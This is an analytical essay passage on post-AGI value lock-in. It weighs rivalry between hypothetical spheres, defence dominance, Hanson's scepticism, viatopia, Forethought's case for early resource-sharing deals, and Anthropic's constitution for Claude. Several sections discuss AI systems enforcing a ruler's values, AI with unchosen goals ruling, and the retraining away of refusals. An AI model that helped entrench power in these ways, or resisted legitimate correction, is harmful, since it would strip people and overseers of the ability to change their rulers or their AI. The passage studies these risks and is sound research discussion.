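Foreign competition has often forced governments to change. Japan had almost given up guns during its long isolation, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Defeat in the Crimean War helped persuade Russia's tsar to free the serfs in 1861. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, whom *AGI and Lock-in* cites, Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would face no such pressure. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson adds that governments without outside competitors are freer to suppress dissent and entrench themselves.

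Rivalry would also make lock-in technically harder, which is the best reason to expect it to keep spheres changing. *AGI and Lock-in* mostly considers an institution that already dominates the world. Such an institution can rely on slow, expensive AI systems that it has checked thoroughly, because it can forbid anyone to build better ones and halt any research that might unsettle its values. Abbey couldn't safely do this while Bazaar's AI was improving every month. It would have to put new systems in charge before its trusted older ones had fully checked them, and its values might drift each time.

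But competition may no longer affect a society's values as it once did. The tsar needed willing soldiers and productive peasants, so military weakness gave him a reason to treat people better. If AI systems can pursue any goal equally well, a devout army fights no worse than a tolerant one. And unlike Soviet officials, who could become disillusioned, AI officials designed to love the faith might not doubt it even after reading about Bazaar's wealth.

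An enemy abroad also gives a ruler an excuse to demand conformity at home. In 1937 and 1938, Stalin's police shot more than 100,000 people as supposed spies for Poland. Abbey's ruler could likewise call every dissenter an agent of Bazaar and treat foreign AI models, which might tell residents the truth about their government, as weapons.

### Rivals that cannot conquer each other

Military pressure pushes a sphere to change only if the sphere could lose. Castles and trenches once gave defenders the advantage, until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could give defenders a permanent advantage, especially in space, where star systems may be very hard to capture. If defenders still had the advantage after people had invented every important weapon, no new weapon could take it away. Each sphere could then keep its original territory indefinitely, even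 if it fell behind the others.

If attackers have the advantage, rivalry may not last. Suppose there is a 10% chance each century that one sphere conquers all the others. The chance that only one is left after 1,000 years is then 65%. Military competition can therefore keep spheres changing only while each can threaten the others and none wins. MacAskill doubts that several equal powers will emerge at all. He expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead, because AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into an enormous one.

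Treaties could end the competition too. Abbey and Bazaar might agree that all police and military AI in both territories will enforce a treaty, even against the rulers who signed it. Each side would inspect the other's systems to confirm this, which would require reading an AI's goals from its weights far more reliably than anyone can today. Both rulers would have good reasons to sign, since they would avoid an arms race and perhaps a war. But the treaty could also forbid either sphere from broadcasting to the other's residents or sheltering its dissidents, and the AI systems would enforce those clauses as strictly as a ban on invasion.

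### Reasons to doubt that values can be frozen

Hanson is sceptical of value lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he observes that cities, clubs and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Individuals also change their minds over a lifetime. MacAskill could answer that organisations change because their members do, and that AGI would replace the members.

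That answer doesn't address Hanson's point that software decays too. Programmers keep patching a large system as its surroundings change, its parts become entangled, and eventually someone has to rewrite it from scratch. Hanson sees similar decay in legal systems, old firms and empires. Abbey could avoid accumulating patches by going back to its original AGI, but that AGI would need to learn more and more before it could understand the world it was judging.

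However, a sphere can decay without becoming open to change. The ageing systems Hanson describes grow more rigid before they fail, so the residents of a decaying sphere might wait centuries for change and then see the sphere collapse.

Researchers also disagree about how much rulers' deaths contribute to change. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, also cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggests that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so immortality alone wouldn't do much to keep a sphere from changing.

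80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says lasting totalitarian rule would be hard to achieve. A regime would have to control a large part of the world and then eliminate external competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. Defence dominance would make this easier by removing much of the external threat. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critic on the blog Crooked Timber questions MacAskill's comparison of society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set hard. The critic finds it contentious that people can shape future values at all, or that history tends to move from flexibility to rigidity. If people can't predict how their efforts will shape values, a founder who tries to make values permanent may also fail.

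Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure about AI systems' loyalty than about storage or defence. They know of no decisive objection to permanently stable AI values, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, since a regime could achieve it by giving up progress altogether. A ruler with dangerous neighbours would find that option much less attractive. They also think that if people never learn to control AI's goals, AI systems with goals nobody chose would probably rule, which would do little to help the residents of Abbey.

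### Viatopia and the long reflection

Some proposals would use the same technology to keep choices open. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill defines viatopia as a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares this to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but knows that a good education will help. His provisional list of conditions includes material wealth, little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid wars and to trade. He also wants many different futures to remain possible, people to be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments to win over time.

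The long reflection, which MacAskill and Ord proposed earlier, is one form viatopia could take. Humanity would first make itself safe from disaster, then debate what a good society is, perhaps for centuries, before doing anything irreversible.

Abbey clearly fails MacAskill's conditions, because no argument against the faith can win there. Three spheres with free debate might meet them. Viatopia would therefore fix the conditions for argument and leave the final values open, but MacAskill doesn't say who would maintain those conditions. He also wants them to be hard to overturn. In his book he called this the lock-in paradox, meaning that society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that any power strong enough to run a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could freeze values itself.

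As a partial solution, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests making an institution resist all change except through a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection. An AGI in Bazaar could protect elections and a free press as firmly as Abbey's AGI protects the faith. Each sphere could do this without an enforcer above it. But if Bazaar's government could design its voters, it would win every election even if the AGI counted the votes fairly, so the constitution would also have to restrict the design of minds.

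### Deals made before anyone is ahead

Most advice about lock-in is to postpone big decisions, but Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a case for an exception. Just as people can insure a house only before it burns down, rival powers may be willing to share the future only while neither knows who would otherwise win.

In the paper's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive advantage and end up with 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1. With a deal, each gets 5,000. Forethought assumes that both value resources logarithmically, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. If each has an even chance of winning, the gamble is worth the same to them as a guaranteed 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1), and the deal gives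 each of them fifty times that amount.

The same formula shows what happens as one side pulls ahead:

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Would both accept 5,000 each? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| 70% | 631 | 16 | Yes |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | No |

Whatever the odds, some deal would leave both sides better off than no deal, but an even split is possible only while the American chance is between about 8% and 92%.

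The result depends heavily on how rulers value resources. If each extra unit is worth as much as the last, an even gamble is worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the deal. A ruler who wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with worshippers might well prefer to gamble.

An early deal would fix how much each power gets but not what it does with its share. It could prevent one ruler from controlling everything, and Forethought hopes that even two systems would allow comparison and trade. However, dividing resources would not require either power to let its residents leave, vote or read foreign news, so a deal could guarantee Abbey's ruler control over half the universe and everyone in it.

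Enforcement is also difficult, since a power that became strong enough to take everything would have little fear of sanctions. Forethought considers several ways around this:

- **Growing in step.** Each side watches the other and retaliates against small violations, much as the Americans and Soviets used satellites and inspections to verify arms treaties.
- **Binding themselves.** Each side gives AI systems the power to punish its own government for breaking the deal, and lets the other side inspect them.
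- **Building a joint force.** Both sides create an AI-controlled military that is loyal only to the agreement, which would be a version of the neutral enforcer in meta-utopia designs.
- **Merging.** The powers share more and more functions until they depend on each other, as members of the European Union did with trade and currency.

A simple example shows when growing in step would work. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a year to each side. A side that cheats gets 5 that year, but only 0.5 a year afterwards, because its rival retaliates. Neither side gains by cheating if both value next year at least 89% as much as this year. But this calculation fails if a single act of cheating can bring permanent victory, since nobody would be left to retaliate. Secret weapons programmes make that a real danger. Forethought is unsure whether such a deal could hold but is more hopeful than not.

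Readers proposed alternatives in the comments on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary of the paper. OscarD worried that two rival camps would bring war and threats into space, and suggested that the powers jointly build a single superintelligence and give each side some influence over its decisions. Michael Dickens replied that powers able to cooperate that well should agree not to build superintelligence until they know how to make it safe. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested agreeing only on general principles and letting wiser successors work out the terms. That might suit open societies, but in a frozen sphere the founder would have designed the successors.

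### Agreements that expire

Rulers who doubt their own foresight could sign temporary agreements. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. In 1991, they agreed to ban mining there. Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first worldwide satellite network, also began under interim agreements. Forethought suggests that a first deal between great powers might cover only the resources they could use within about twenty years, with a commitment to negotiate again before the deal ends.

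A twenty-year deal would secure peace and settle the division of resources for one generation, and leave everything after that open. But nobody could force the parties to renew it on the same terms. If the American chance of winning had risen to 95% by the time it expired, China would accept as little as 2 units rather than risk getting 1, so it might lose nearly all of its half. Both sides would foresee this and might race to be the stronger one when talks began, which could make the deal collapse early.

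A time limit on a treaty also doesn't limit a ruler's power at home. Twenty years of peace might give Abbey's ruler enough time to reach lock-in escape velocity. To help residents, the expiry date would have to apply to the ruler's powers, so that the surveillance system or the AI police, for example, would shut down unless the public voted to keep them. Even that wouldn't work if the ruler had taught everyone to vote for keeping them.

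### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

AI companies already write rules for how their models should act, and those rules could affect who can build a sphere. In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes this passage and calls the constitution the most sophisticated document of its kind. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi interprets the instruction to be "broadly safe" as an attempt to postpone humanity's biggest decisions so that pluralism survives.

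A rule of this kind could restore a check that AI would otherwise remove. Many regimes have fallen because soldiers or police refused to obey them, and AI systems that refuse to help with a coup could have the same effect. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill says an AI's character matters most in rare situations, such as attempts to seize power and constitutional crises. He also notes that a few people in a few companies now decide that character.

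The rule leaves open which kinds of power are legitimate. Abbey's ruler might have won a fair election before starting to remake the schools. The rule also doesn't bind anyone who uses a different model. A government that wanted obedient AI could train its own or retrain one that anyone can download. The constitution may even reduce variety among the people who use Claude, if *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* is right that a developer's values draw subcultures together.

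Anthropic enforces the constitution mainly by training Claude to follow it. The company also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate decisions to shut it down or retrain it, because training may have given it bad values. So later leaders with a legitimate claim to control the company could train away Claude's refusals. A constitution that nobody could amend would prevent that, but it would also preserve any mistakes in it. thezvi thinks it is much too early to make the document hard to change.
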